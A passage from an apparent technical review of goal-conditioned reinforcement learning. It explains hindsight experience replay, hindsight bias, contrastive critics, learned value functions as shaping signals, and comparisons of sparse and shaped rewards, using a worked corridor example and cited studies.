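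Factorising can also fill gaps in the table. Suppose the learner has the values V(0,4) = 0.729, V(3,4) = 1 and V(3,5) = 0.9, but not V(0,5). If one number per row and column is enough, then the entries in rows 0 and 3 have the same ratio in every column, so the missing entry must be 0.9 × 0.729 / 1 = 0.6561, which is correct. This calculation works without a neural network, but it needs at least one known value for goal 5. If the agent has never reached cell 5, the whole column is empty, and the learner can fill it only with the sub-network that computes ψ(g) from a description of the goal.

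The known values have to come from somewhere. In some experiments Schaul and colleagues supplied the true ones, and in others they trained a Horde to estimate them. They also trained the UVFA by direct bootstrapping, which is Q-learning with the goal as an extra input:

Q(s,a,g) ← Q(s,a,g) + η [ r_g + γ_g maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,g) − Q(s,a,g) ].

Here r_g and γ_g are the reward and discount for goal g. The learner picks a stored transition and a goal at random and applies the update. It can use any transition for any goal because Q-learning is off-policy.

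Direct bootstrapping is prone to instability, as is Q-learning with a network in general. Smaller learning rates sometimes help, but they slow learning. The other remedy is to replace the dot product with γ raised to the distance between the two lists, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, where the true values lie. In the corridor, this design is exact with a single number per list if ψ(g) is the number of the goal cell and φ(s,a) is the number of the cell that the action leads to. A step right from cell 0 leaves the agent four cells from cell 5, so Q(0, right, 5) = 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. A step left from cell 2 also leaves it four cells away, so it has the same value.

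Random goals work tolerably in a small grid, where the goal is sometimes the cell that the transition entered. If the goal is the exact position of a box on a table, a random goal almost never matches the position the box reached. Nearly every update then has a reward of 0 and a target of 0, as in the original sparse-reward problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that training a universal policy with a yes-or-no reward and randomly drawn goals doesn't work very well in practice.

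### Hindsight experience replay

The remedy in hindsight experience replay is to choose goals that suit the experience. The designer provides a goal test, f_g(s), and a map m from each state to a goal that the state achieves, so that f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s.

The map is usually trivial. If a goal is a complete state, then m(s) = s. If the state is a point (x, y) and a goal specifies only the x coordinate, then m(x, y) = x. For a robot moving a box, m(s) is the box's current position, regardless of what the arm is doing. The map only specifies where things are, without rating how good that is.

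Training then repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal g, and let the agent act until the episode ends.
2. Store every transition in the replay buffer with goal g and the reward that g's goal test gives.
3. Use m to pick one or more replay goals g′, normally goals that the agent reached during the episode.
4. Store every transition again with g′ in place of g, and recompute the reward with the goal test for g′.
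5. Update the network on random batches that contain both kinds of copy.

The fourth step is relabelling, which is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 whatever the agent's goal. An agent pursuing g′ might have chosen a different action, but an off-policy learner can still learn from this one.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways to pick replay goals. The "final" strategy uses the goal achieved in the last state of the episode. "Future" picks k random states that came after the transition in the same episode, "episode" picks k random states from anywhere in the episode, and "random" picks k states from all of training. The future strategy with k equal to 4 or 8 worked best in their simulated robot tasks, likely because the transition was on the way to the goal, whereas the episode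 strategy may pick a state the agent had already left. Results got worse when k was above 8, because copies with the original goal then made up too little of the buffer.

Early in training, the agent doesn't get far, so its replay goals are easy. As it improves, it gets further and the goals become harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, since nobody has to plan the order.

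However, relabelling with past outcomes can only supply goals the agent has reached. If a robot never lifts a box, none of its replay goals will be in the air. For their lifting task, the researchers at first had to start half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that the agent could learn without this help if some of its goals were on the table.

The method's first demonstration was the bit-flipping task, in which an agent flips one bit at a time to match a target row. Suppose it starts from 0000 with the target 1111 and flips bits 2, 4, 2 and 1. It ends at 1001 and has received −1 at every step. Relabelled with the target 1001, the same episode ends in success. In 2017, a deep Q-network solved rows of up to 50 bits with relabelling, compared with 13 without it.

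A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible targets, so the network can have trained on only a tiny fraction of them. It must have learned something that applies to all of them, such as flipping a bit that differs from the target. The task was well suited to goal generalisation because the same rule works for every bit and every target. It was also well suited to shaping, since a simple distance penalty solves it.

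### A failed walk in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the corridor sets out for cell 5, steps right three times and runs out of time in cell 3. All three transitions have a reward of 0 for goal 5, so, as before, Q-learning learns nothing from them.

Now relabel the episode with goal 3. The step from cell 2 to cell 3 enters the goal, so its reward becomes 1. With a learning rate of 1, and working backwards from the last transition, the updates give

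V(2,3) = 1, V(1,3) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and V(0,3) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The future strategy can also pick cells 1 and 2 as goals, which gives three more values:

| Agent's cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | no data | no data |
| 1 | no data | 1 | 0.9 | no data | no data |
| 2 | no data | no data | 1 | no data | no data |

All six values are correct and fit the pattern γ^(g−s−1). A network that learns this pattern will output V(0,5) = 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, although the agent has never visited cell 5.

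This prediction assumes that the same gap between the agent and the goal has the same value everywhere in the corridor, which is enough by itself to give V(3,5) = 0.9. It also assumes that the pattern continues to gaps larger than any in the data, but the six values don't determine how it continues. A straight line through the values for gaps of 1 and 2 gives 0.8 for a gap of 3, which is almost right, and 0.6 for a gap of 5. Either prediction would be good enough here, because the agent only needs the estimates to rise as it gets closer to the goal.

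### A locked door

If a locked door with no key stood between cells 3 and 4, the recorded episode would be the same, because the agent ran out of time before it could try the door. The relabelled values would also be the same and still correct. A network trained on them would again output V(0,5) = 0.6561, but the true value would now be 0.

With or without a door in the corridor, the goal test, the map, the recomputed rewards and the updates for goals 1 to 3 are correct, and all of them would work with a table of separate entries instead of a network. But in such a table the entries for goal 5 would stay at 0 however many relabelled episodes ended in cell 3, so everything the agent learns about cell 5 from those episodes comes from the network's extrapolation across goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that an agent can learn to achieve a goal it has never observed, provided the method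 is combined with a powerful function approximator. Only experiments can show whether real networks extrapolate correctly, and Schaul and colleagues' tests on unseen goals had mixed results.

More experience can correct the mistake. The agent walks to cell 3 and pushes against the door, which leaves it in cell 3 with a reward of 0. The target for that action is 0.9 times the estimated value of cell 3, so an estimate of 0.9 falls to 0.81 and then towards 0 with further attempts. Only transitions stored with the original goal provide this correction. The relabelled copies never have cell 4 or 5 as their goal, so they still fit the pattern that caused the error.

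A designer who used distance to the goal as a potential would make the same mistake about the door. Neither method has information about the part of the corridor the agent hasn't seen.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

Relabelling can go wrong even for goals the agent has reached, if its actions don't always have the same result. Suppose the agent in cell 0 can also jump. One jump in ten lands in cell 3, and the others land in a pit, which ends the episode. For goal 3, jumping is worth 0.1 and walking is worth 0.81.

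Suppose the agent aims for cell 3 and jumps 100 times. The copies with the original goal contain 10 successes and 90 failures, which is accurate. The final strategy then stores the 10 successful jumps again with goal 3 and the 90 failures with the pit as their goal. For goal 3, the buffer now contains 20 successes in 110 jumps, or 18%. Jumps aimed at other cells inflate this rate further, because they enter the data for goal 3 only when they end there.

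*Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes this hindsight bias to choosing the replay goal after seeing the outcome. This has the same effect as changing the environment so that actions lead to the goal more often, so the agent underestimates its chance of failure. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that hindsight experience replay is unbiased in deterministic environments, such as the corridor and many simulated robot tasks. It also constructs stochastic environments in which the method overestimates the value of an action.

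*USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the relabelled samples to undo the effect of choosing the goal afterwards, and reports higher success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes.

### Why relabelling is not shaping

Relabelling and shaping both give the learner more non-zero signals, and some papers describe them in the same words. *Soft Hindsight Experience Replay* (2020) divides hindsight experience replay into two techniques, "reward shaping and goal relabelling", and uses "reward shaping" to mean making the reward depend on the goal. But its reward is 0 when the agent is within a small distance of the goal and −1 everywhere else. This is a sparse reward, because an agent just outside that distance gets the same −1 as one much farther away.

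Other papers, such as *GCHR* (2025), invite the same confusion by describing relabelled failures as a dense learning signal. The signal is dense in the buffer, where a large share of the stored episodes now contain a success, but the reward function for any particular goal is still sparse. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes relabelling more carefully, as a way to make positive signals much more frequent while keeping the meaning of the original task.

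When the agent steps from cell 2 to cell 3, shaping for goal 5 gives it a positive reward because it is now closer to cell 5. Relabelling leaves the reward for goal 5 at 0 and gives the same step a reward of 1 for goal 3, which the step achieves.

Reward shaping and relabelling fail in different ways. A badly shaped reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal, as it did for the bicycle that rode in circles. Relabelling can still lead to wrong value estimates, through hindsight bias or poor extrapolation, but it doesn't change the reward for any goal, so it can't make riding in circles better than reaching the goal.

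*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) gives another account of relabelling, as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal. The paper shows that relabelling an episode with its final state is inverse reinforcement learning for one particular family of rewards, in which ending anywhere except the goal gives a reward of negative infinity and everything else gives zero. Slow and fast routes to the goal score equally under such a reward, and the paper acknowledges that people rarely measure success this way. Its broader version of relabelling can also assign an episode to tasks that don't consist of reaching a state.

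### Goals written in words

The map m takes one line of code when a goal is a position. It is much harder to provide when the goal is a written instruction, since a recording of a robot doesn't come with a sentence describing what the robot achieved. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to write that sentence. They train robot policies that produce movements from camera images and an instruction.

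Their base algorithm, GRPO, has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the algorithm learns nothing. The new method then picks one of the failures and gives the vision-language model its video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model can output that nothing meaningful happened. Otherwise, it writes an instruction that fits what the robot did and scores every attempt in the group against that instruction, giving unclear cases 0.5.

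For example, Xu and colleagues told a robot to close a microwave. It never succeeded at first, but it sometimes put a mug inside or pulled the door open, and these attempts were relabelled as successes at other instructions. The method could use nearly 80% of the groups of attempts, almost all of which GRPO would have discarded, and the robot learned to close the microwave in 60% of trials in simulation. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that it reused what it had learned about the door and about opening. As in the corridor, the relabelled attempts contain no example of the target task, so any improvement on it has to come from the network's generalisation.

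Relabelling is harder with GRPO than with Q-learning because GRPO needs data from a policy that was following the same instruction. An exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the original one, then multiplies these ratios over all the steps so far. Over a long episode this product shrinks towards zero, and its median in the data was about 2 × 10⁻¹². The method therefore corrects each step separately, which introduces a small bias but keeps the numbers usable.

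Xu and colleagues also distinguish relabelling from shaping. Learned progress rewards refine an attempt's score for the instruction the robot was given, while relabelling changes which instruction the attempt is credited to. With relabelling, an attempt can therefore be useful even if it made no progress on the original task.

*RELACE* (2026) adapts the idea to language agents, which act by writing text. After an episode, it adds the observed outcome to the agent's prompt and, without having the agent act again, measures how much this changes the probability of each action the agent took. These changes indicate which actions were connected with the outcome, so the method uses hindsight to assign credit to individual actions.

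### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Hindsight experience replay still computes a reward for every goal and spreads value backwards with the Bellman equation. Contrastive reinforcement learning does neither and learns directly which states tend to follow which. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method and suggests that relabelling is better seen as a complete learning algorithm than as a trick to add to one.

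The learner takes a state and action from the buffer and pairs them with two other states. The positive example, s⁺, is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode. The negative example, s⁻, is a future state drawn from the buffer at random. A network called the critic then learns to tell them apart. It has the same two-stream form as a UVFA, f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a) · ψ(g), and training maximises

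log σ(f(s,a,s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,s⁻))),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The critic's output therefore rises for states that really did follow and falls for random ones.

The learner applies the discount when it chooses a positive example, picking the state k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so nearby states come up more often. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent that walks right from cell 0 has cell 1 as its positive example with probability 0.1, cell 2 with probability 0.09 and cell 3 with probability 0.081. These are the relabelled values 1, 0.9 and 0.81, each multiplied by 0.1. Counting which states follow which, with this weighting, gives the same information as the Bellman updates.

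Eysenbach and colleagues prove this in general. For a perfectly trained critic,

exp f(s,a,g) = Q(s,a,g) / p(g),

where Q is the value for a reward equal to (1 − γ) times the probability of being at the goal on the next step, and p(g) is how common the state g is among future states in the buffer. The learner never computes this reward, which appears only in the proof. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest critic output is also the one with the highest value. A second network, the policy, learns to choose that action.

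The method also handles the risky jump better. The learner draws positive examples from all the states that followed a jump, including the pit, so the critic can learn that only one jump in ten leads to cell 3.

The critic measures what past behaviour achieved, averaged over all the goals the agent was pursuing at the time, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy. In a corridor where the agent has wandered at random, the critic's estimate for reaching cell 5 is too low everywhere. But it is still higher for a step right than for a step left, so the new policy goes right more often and collects better data for the next round.

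Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round improves the policy, up to a small error, if states and actions are few enough for a table and the critic is perfect. The proof also requires the learner to discard episodes whose probability would have been very different under the goal that the agent actually reached. This filter could make performance worse, so they left it out of their main experiments. The method only applies to tasks that consist of reaching a state, and they leave open how to extend it to other rewards.

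Researchers usually train a goal-reaching agent by giving it goals of varying difficulty. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that the agent can do better if it always aims for the one hard goal. They still trained the policy network on many goals from the replay buffer, and performance dropped when they didn't. Random actions never solved any of their three robot-arm tasks in 600,000 episodes per task, but their agent first succeeded after about 3,000 to 16,000 attempts. Before that, it learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. They had expected the method to explore badly, since the critic's estimates for a goal the agent has never reached should be meaningless.

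*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the agent's exploration. At the start of training, the network represents all states similarly, so every state looks like the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, contrastive training makes their representations less similar to the goal's. The policy steers the agent towards states whose representations resemble the goal's, which are now the ones it hasn't visited. Once the agent finds the goal, the representations of states on the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent stops exploring and repeats the path.

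To test how much of this depends on a neural network, they replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate list of numbers for each state. The agent still explored effectively in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But when they stored one independent number for every pair of state and goal, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Efficient exploration therefore depends mainly on a compact representation in which many pairs share the same numbers, much like Schaul and colleagues' factorised table. A neural network helps further, because ruling out one state also lowers the estimates for similar states nearby.

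Later work has made contrastive reinforcement learning much stronger. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) increased network depth from the typical four or so layers to up to 1,024, and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50. The gains often came in jumps as depth increased. In one task, a simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) combined the contrastive critic with PPO. The agent increases the probability of an action when the critic rates it above the policy's average action in the same state. It needs no reward function or replay buffer, and it matched or outperformed PPO with hand-written dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks.

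## The case that a learned value function is itself a shaping signal

The ideal potential for a goal is its optimal value function, which is what a universal value function approximator (UVFA) estimates for every goal. A network that generalises to a goal the agent has never reached therefore also supplies a potential for that goal:

Φ_g(s) = V(s,g).

If so, shaping and goal generalisation share one mechanism.

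Rough estimates from the network can still work as a shaping signal. Suppose a network has trained only on nearby goals in the corridor and extrapolates their values linearly, giving cells 0 to 4 values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for goal 5. Three of these five values are wrong. With them as the potential, though, every step right earns between 0 and 0.03, including the task reward at the goal, and every step left earns between −0.19 and −0.06. The agent can therefore recognise a wrong step from a single reward, even though it has never visited cell 5.

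In *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2021) learn values from one set of tasks and use them to shape rewards in another. This answers the objection that the argument is circular because an agent that already knew the optimal values would have little left to learn.

### Shaping learned from earlier tasks

The idea is older than the UVFA. Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, proposed that an agent facing a series of related tasks should learn its own shaping function. Their example is a robot that must find a heat source in one building after another. The robot's map position identifies its state only within a single building, but a temperature reading means the same thing in all of them. After each task, the agent therefore fits a function that predicts its learned values from sensor readings, and in the next task it uses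 this function to set the initial value estimate of each new state. Konidaris and Barto note that using the function as a shaping reward would be equivalent to using it to set initial values, as Wiewiora had proved.

They tested this on an agent that had to move a rod around obstacles until its tip touched a target. Five beacons gave off signals that faded with distance, and one of them stood on the target. The agent trained in worlds of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 units, then was tested in one of 40 by 40. After training in a single world, it needed significantly fewer steps to find the target for the first time. It did even better when three beacons surrounded the target and none stood on it. The shaping function worked without taking the goal as an input because the beacons stood in the same relation to the target in every world.

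Konidaris and Barto considered this a safer way to generalise than using a value network. The learned function only sets the initial values of new states and doesn't change the values of states the agent has visited, so a tabular learner that would have converged still does. They didn't expect the function to be accurate. If it were, the agent could hill-climb on it without reinforcement learning.

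Zou and colleagues point out that one function fitted to the values from many tasks averages them where the tasks disagree. To avoid this, they use meta-learning, training a network's starting parameters so that a single update on a new task improves the fit to that task. Their network splits its estimate of Q(s,a) into a value V(s), which serves as the potential, and an advantage A(s,a), which compares the actions available in a state.

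On a new task, the agent alternates between training A on the shaped reward and moving V towards V(s) + maxₐ A(s,a). The error that the first of these updates reduces is

[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ maxₐ′ A(s′,a′) − A(s,a),

and regrouping the terms gives

r + γ [V(s′) + maxₐ′ A(s′,a′)] − [V(s) + A(s,a)].

This is the ordinary Q-learning error for the sum V + A. Shaping with a learned value function is therefore in theory the same as Q-learning from a learned starting point. In practice, however, Zou and colleagues report faster and more stable learning with shaping than with plain Q-learning from meta-learned parameters. Their method also outperformed averaged potentials and, in grid mazes, hand-designed shaping.

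### Rewards from predicted futures

Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, derive a reward from a model of where recorded behaviour leads. Their agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings. A generative model first learns the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of future states s⁺ that follow an action, with later states counting for less. The reward for a goal g is minus the average squared distance from those future states to the goal:

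r(s,a,g) = −E‖s⁺ − g‖².

The model turns random noise into a future state. The method estimates the distance with little computation by measuring how much the model's direction of travel differs from the direction that would carry the noise to the goal.

The average squared distance satisfies a Bellman equation, so this reward is itself a value function. It measures how close to the goal the recorded behaviour tends to stay. An ordinary offline Q-learner then learns a second value function from it. When Venugopal and colleagues skipped this second stage and used the reward directly as Q on a manipulation task, the robot did worse.

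Across 13 datasets recorded from simulated robots, the new reward raised the average success rate from 20.0% to 44.2%. In the largest maze, success rose from 0% to 56%, but on one puzzle it rose only from 18% to 19%. The baseline already relabelled goals, so these gains are in addition to any from relabelling. A reward based on the current state's straight-line distance to the goal did worse than the sparse reward, which suggests that the gain came from the predicted futures. Venugopal and colleagues also matched or beat other methods at controlling a learned model of the plasma in a fusion reactor. They used a model because they couldn't get time on the reactor.

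The agent receives this reward directly, with no subtraction of potentials. Venugopal and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same under four conditions. Actions must have deterministic outcomes, and a shortest path to the goal must exist. States fewer steps from the goal must also be closer to it in a straight line. The recorded behaviour must preserve the order of states by their distance from the goal.

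A wall can break the straight-line condition. If a corridor of 24 cells doubles back on itself in two rows of 12, only a wall separates the start from the goal. Suppose that the recorded agent almost always walked the right way and that the model predicts its futures perfectly. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal has a return of about −368, because the route passes through cells far from the goal, while standing at the wall forever has a return of about −331. The optimal policy has changed without any learning error. With γ = 0.99, waiting is penalised much more heavily and walking is better again. The maze experiments used γ = 0.995, which may be one reason the method worked there.

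*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) uses a goal-conditioned value function more sparingly. Every step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. The method removes this penalty from a recorded step if the value function estimates that the agent is sufficiently closer to the goal 25 steps later. On two mazes and a kitchen task, the average score was 38.8 without the method and also 38.8 when it removed the same share of penalties at random. Removing the penalty from every eligible step gave 41.9, and using the value function to select steps gave 72.6. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the value function's information about which steps led towards the goal, rather than from more frequent reward.

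Zhang states that this is not potential-based shaping and does not guarantee policy invariance. An inaccurate value function can steer learning towards detours. Even with an accurate one, a wasted step can go unpenalised if the next 24 steps make enough progress.

### A reward for resembling the goal

Contrastive reinforcement learning uses no hand-written reward or potential. The policy favours actions with a high critic score, φ(s,a) · ψ(g). Bastankhah and colleagues show that when the agent always aims for one hard goal, it behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states whose representations resemble the goal's.

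Every representation is a list of numbers with length 1, so ψ(s) · ψ(g) measures resemblance on a scale from −1 to 1. The proof starts from an alignment assumption: after training, the representation of a state and action equals the average representation of the states that follow,

φ(s,a) = E[ψ(s_f)].

The average gives the state t steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ. Taking the dot product of both sides with ψ(g) gives

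φ(s,a) · ψ(g) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) ].

The left side of the equation in the paper's Theorem 1 is the score that the policy tries to maximise. The right side, apart from the constant, is a discounted return in which the reward at each step is how closely the current state resembles the goal. The critic is thus a value function for a reward that its own representations define.

The alignment assumption can't hold exactly in general, because the average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues support it in two special cases. If the representations spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, φ(s,a) is proportional to the average, which is enough to leave the best action unchanged. If the recorded paths never share a state, all representations along a path become identical and the assumption holds exactly. Neither case describes early training,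 when all states have nearly the same representation. The theorem is therefore better read as an idealised account of the agent's behaviour, and the experiments have to show how far it applies.

### How the reward moves

A fixed reward of this kind would trap the agent in the first region that looked like the goal. Theorem 2 explains why the resemblance fades. Suppose each visited state's representation starts as a shared part, c ψ(g), plus its own random noise. Contrastive training has to tell the visited states apart, and the shared part doesn't help, so the updates leave it unchanged and enlarge the parts that differ. Rescaling each representation to length 1 then shrinks the shared part.

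For example, if the shared part is 0.9, the rest has length 0.436. When an update enlarges the rest by 10%, the whole list has length 1.02, and rescaling reduces the shared part to 0.883. Repeated updates drive the shared part to 0, until the visited states' representations no longer resemble the goal's. The proof assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed, that the agent hasn't reached the goal, and that all states start out with this shared part.

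That symmetry breaks once the agent visits some rooms before others. The drift continued anyway in a simulated maze of four rooms, where the agent had an imaginary goal that matched no real state. The rooms lost their resemblance to the goal in order, from the first to the last. Once no room resembled the goal, the agent wandered at random.

Resemblance grows again along a successful path because the goal is now a positive example for the states that led to it. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this in their experiments but can't guarantee it in theory.

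They also altered the representations to test whether resemblance to the goal guides the agent. When they gave a patch of one room the goal's representation, the agent visited that room far more and often made a detour to the patch, even in episodes when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found another route. In a third test, they started the agent near the goal partway through training. It headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when it had a shorter path to the goal itself.

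### What the neural network contributes

Bastankhah and colleagues' agent also explored well when a lookup table with 16 numbers for each state replaced the neural network, which is usually credited for goal generalisation. The researchers also gave this agent the true effects of its actions, so it had less to learn than the full method.

The agent's task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which it moves a stack of disks between three pegs. At the start, it most often visited the states that most resembled the goal. The correlation between visits and resemblance turned negative before the agent found the goal, then became positive again afterwards. When the agent used one independent number for each pair of states instead of the lists, it was far slower and ended with a low success rate.

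The likely reason is that a low-rank representation gives each state a short list of numbers, and these lists together have to reproduce a whole table of pairs. An update that separates two visited states therefore also changes how much both resemble the goal. In a table of independent numbers, the entry for a visited state and the goal never changes until the agent reaches the goal, just as the column for cell 5 stayed empty in the corridor.

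This weakens the claim that the exploration depends on the network. The exploration needs generalisation across goals, but shared numbers are enough to provide it. The result supports a modified version of the third position, in which the shaping signal comes from a compact value function, whether or not a network computes it.

The lookup-table experiments used small tasks, and in the worst case a lookup-table agent has to rule out every state. A network generalises to nearby states, so it should have to rule out fewer. In a continuous maze with an irrelevant extra dimension, the network version visited about 40% of the cells, compared with 65% for an agent with a novelty bonus. This is consistent with generalisation reducing the search, but both agents used a network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the network's contribution.

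How the agent collects data also matters. In the four-room maze, an agent that drew a new random goal for each episode didn't bring the visited states' resemblance down to zero, and it often got stuck in small regions where the resemblance stayed slightly higher. Practising on random goals didn't help here, although sharing numbers across goals did.

### Where shaping and value functions part

A value function and a good potential contain the same information. What the agent does with that information depends on how it receives it. Suppose the corridor agent knows the optimal values exactly and receives V*(s′) as a plain reward for entering each cell. From cell 4, entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. Moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 for ever earns

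(0.9 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.47.

Adding the optimal value function V* directly to the reward can make it optimal never to finish the task. Adding γV*(s′) − V*(s) instead leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The contrastive agent avoids this problem because its objective counts time spent at the goal, and no state can resemble the goal more than the goal itself. But a decoy can resemble the goal equally well, which explains the agent's detours to the patch.

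Learned signals also change during training. A changing potential is still guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy if it is handled carefully. The contrastive agent has no such guarantee, and its exploration depends on its learned signal changing.

A shaping signal's source and its form are separate choices. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), a person supplies a simplified model of the task, such as a grid of cells or a set of rooms joined by doors. A planner computes the optimal values in this model, and these values serve as the potential for shaping a goal-conditioned policy's reward. Because the shaping is in potential form, even a very inaccurate model is harmless in the limit, provided that the learning algorithm converges. But the model can still be unhelpful. In a maze with only one room, the room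 model gave almost no feedback and the agent performed poorly.

| Signal | Where it comes from | How the agent receives it | Can its errors change the optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett and Saisubramanian | A person's simplified model | Potential difference | No |
| Konidaris and Barto | Values from earlier tasks | Starting estimates in a table | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Values from earlier tasks | Potential difference | No, once the potential settles |
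| Venugopal and colleagues | Recorded behaviour | Plain reward | Yes, outside the four conditions |
| Zhang | Recorded behaviour | Cancelled step costs | Yes |
| Bastankhah and colleagues | The agent's own experience | Implicit plain reward | Yes |

Even when a shaping signal has a safe form, its source matters because the source determines where the errors are. A person who knows about a locked door can include it in the model even if the agent has never tried it. A learned value function is most accurate where the agent has already been, but for a new goal it has to guide the agent through places where experience has not yet corrected its estimates.

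## Which approach learns better in direct comparisons

Relabelling has matched or outperformed shaped rewards in most direct comparisons. But researchers have seldom compared it with the theoretically recommended form of shaping, and they have often changed the learning algorithm or the agent's inputs along with the reward.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues compared sparse and shaped rewards on a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm kept its fingers locked and moved a box to a target on the table. In sliding, it had to hit a puck hard enough to reach a target beyond the arm's reach and stop there. In pick-and-place, it carried a box to a target in the air. The sparse reward was −1 at every step until the object was close enough to the target.

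The learner was DDPG, which extends deep Q-learning to continuous movements by training a second network to choose the action. With the sparse reward alone, it solved none of the three tasks. The researchers then tried 44 settings of a novelty bonus, but the arm made some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly, although sliding required the "future" strategy for choosing replay goals. The pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five attempts on a real arm, and in all five after retraining with noisy observations.

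"Hindsight Experience Replay" also repeats the experiment with the same goal in every episode. Relabelling still helped a great deal, but the robot arm learned faster when the goals varied. The paper therefore recommends training on many goals even if only one of them matters.

To test shaping, they replaced the sparse reward with

r = λdᵖ − d′ᵖ,

where d and d′ are the object's distances from the target before and after the action, and λ is 0 or 1. With λ = 0, the arm pays a penalty at every step for the remaining distance. With λ = 1, it earns reward for reducing the distance. DDPG solved none of the tasks with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help either.

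Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons why shaping can hinder learning. The first is that the shaped reward measures something quite different from success. For example, moving a box from 30 cm to 8 cm away from the target cuts a squared-distance penalty from 900 to 64. Moving it another 2 cm cuts the penalty only to 36 but turns a failure into a success, because a push succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of the target. The second is that shaping penalises the arm for pushing the box the wrong way, which it often does before it has learned to control the box. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

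These results don't count against potential-based shaping, which would have kept the sparse reward and added a discounted distance term to it. The reward with λ = 1 looks similar but lacks the discount. If dₜ now stands for the distance at step t, raised to the power p, the return over an endless episode is

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The reward with λ = 0 penalises exactly the sum in brackets. The two rewards therefore rank policies from a given start the same way, so both are versions of a plain distance penalty. If the researchers had included the discount, the distance terms would have cancelled, and without a task reward the arm would have had nothing to learn.

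The published result for pick-and-place also relied on starting half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

### Fast learning and good final behaviour

Sparse rewards can work without relabelling if the agent often succeeds by chance. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target, using three different rewards:

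| Reward | Value at each step | When the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped |

The comparison used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions, with the same settings for all three rewards and 30 runs for each. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. Learning with the minimum-time reward was slower and results varied more between runs, but the final policies were better. These policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer.

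On the hard version, the minimum-time agents scored higher on the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. A misspecified reward therefore can't be the only reason the agents trained on the guiding reward were slow, because they failed to find the best policy even under that reward.

However, the three tasks also ended episodes differently. Only the minimum-time agents had to slow down to finish an episode, which may have taught them to stay on the target. When Vasan and colleagues tested the other agents on the minimum-time task, those agents struggled to slow almost to a stop. The guiding reward was also not potential-based, so this comparison was another test of a replacement reward.

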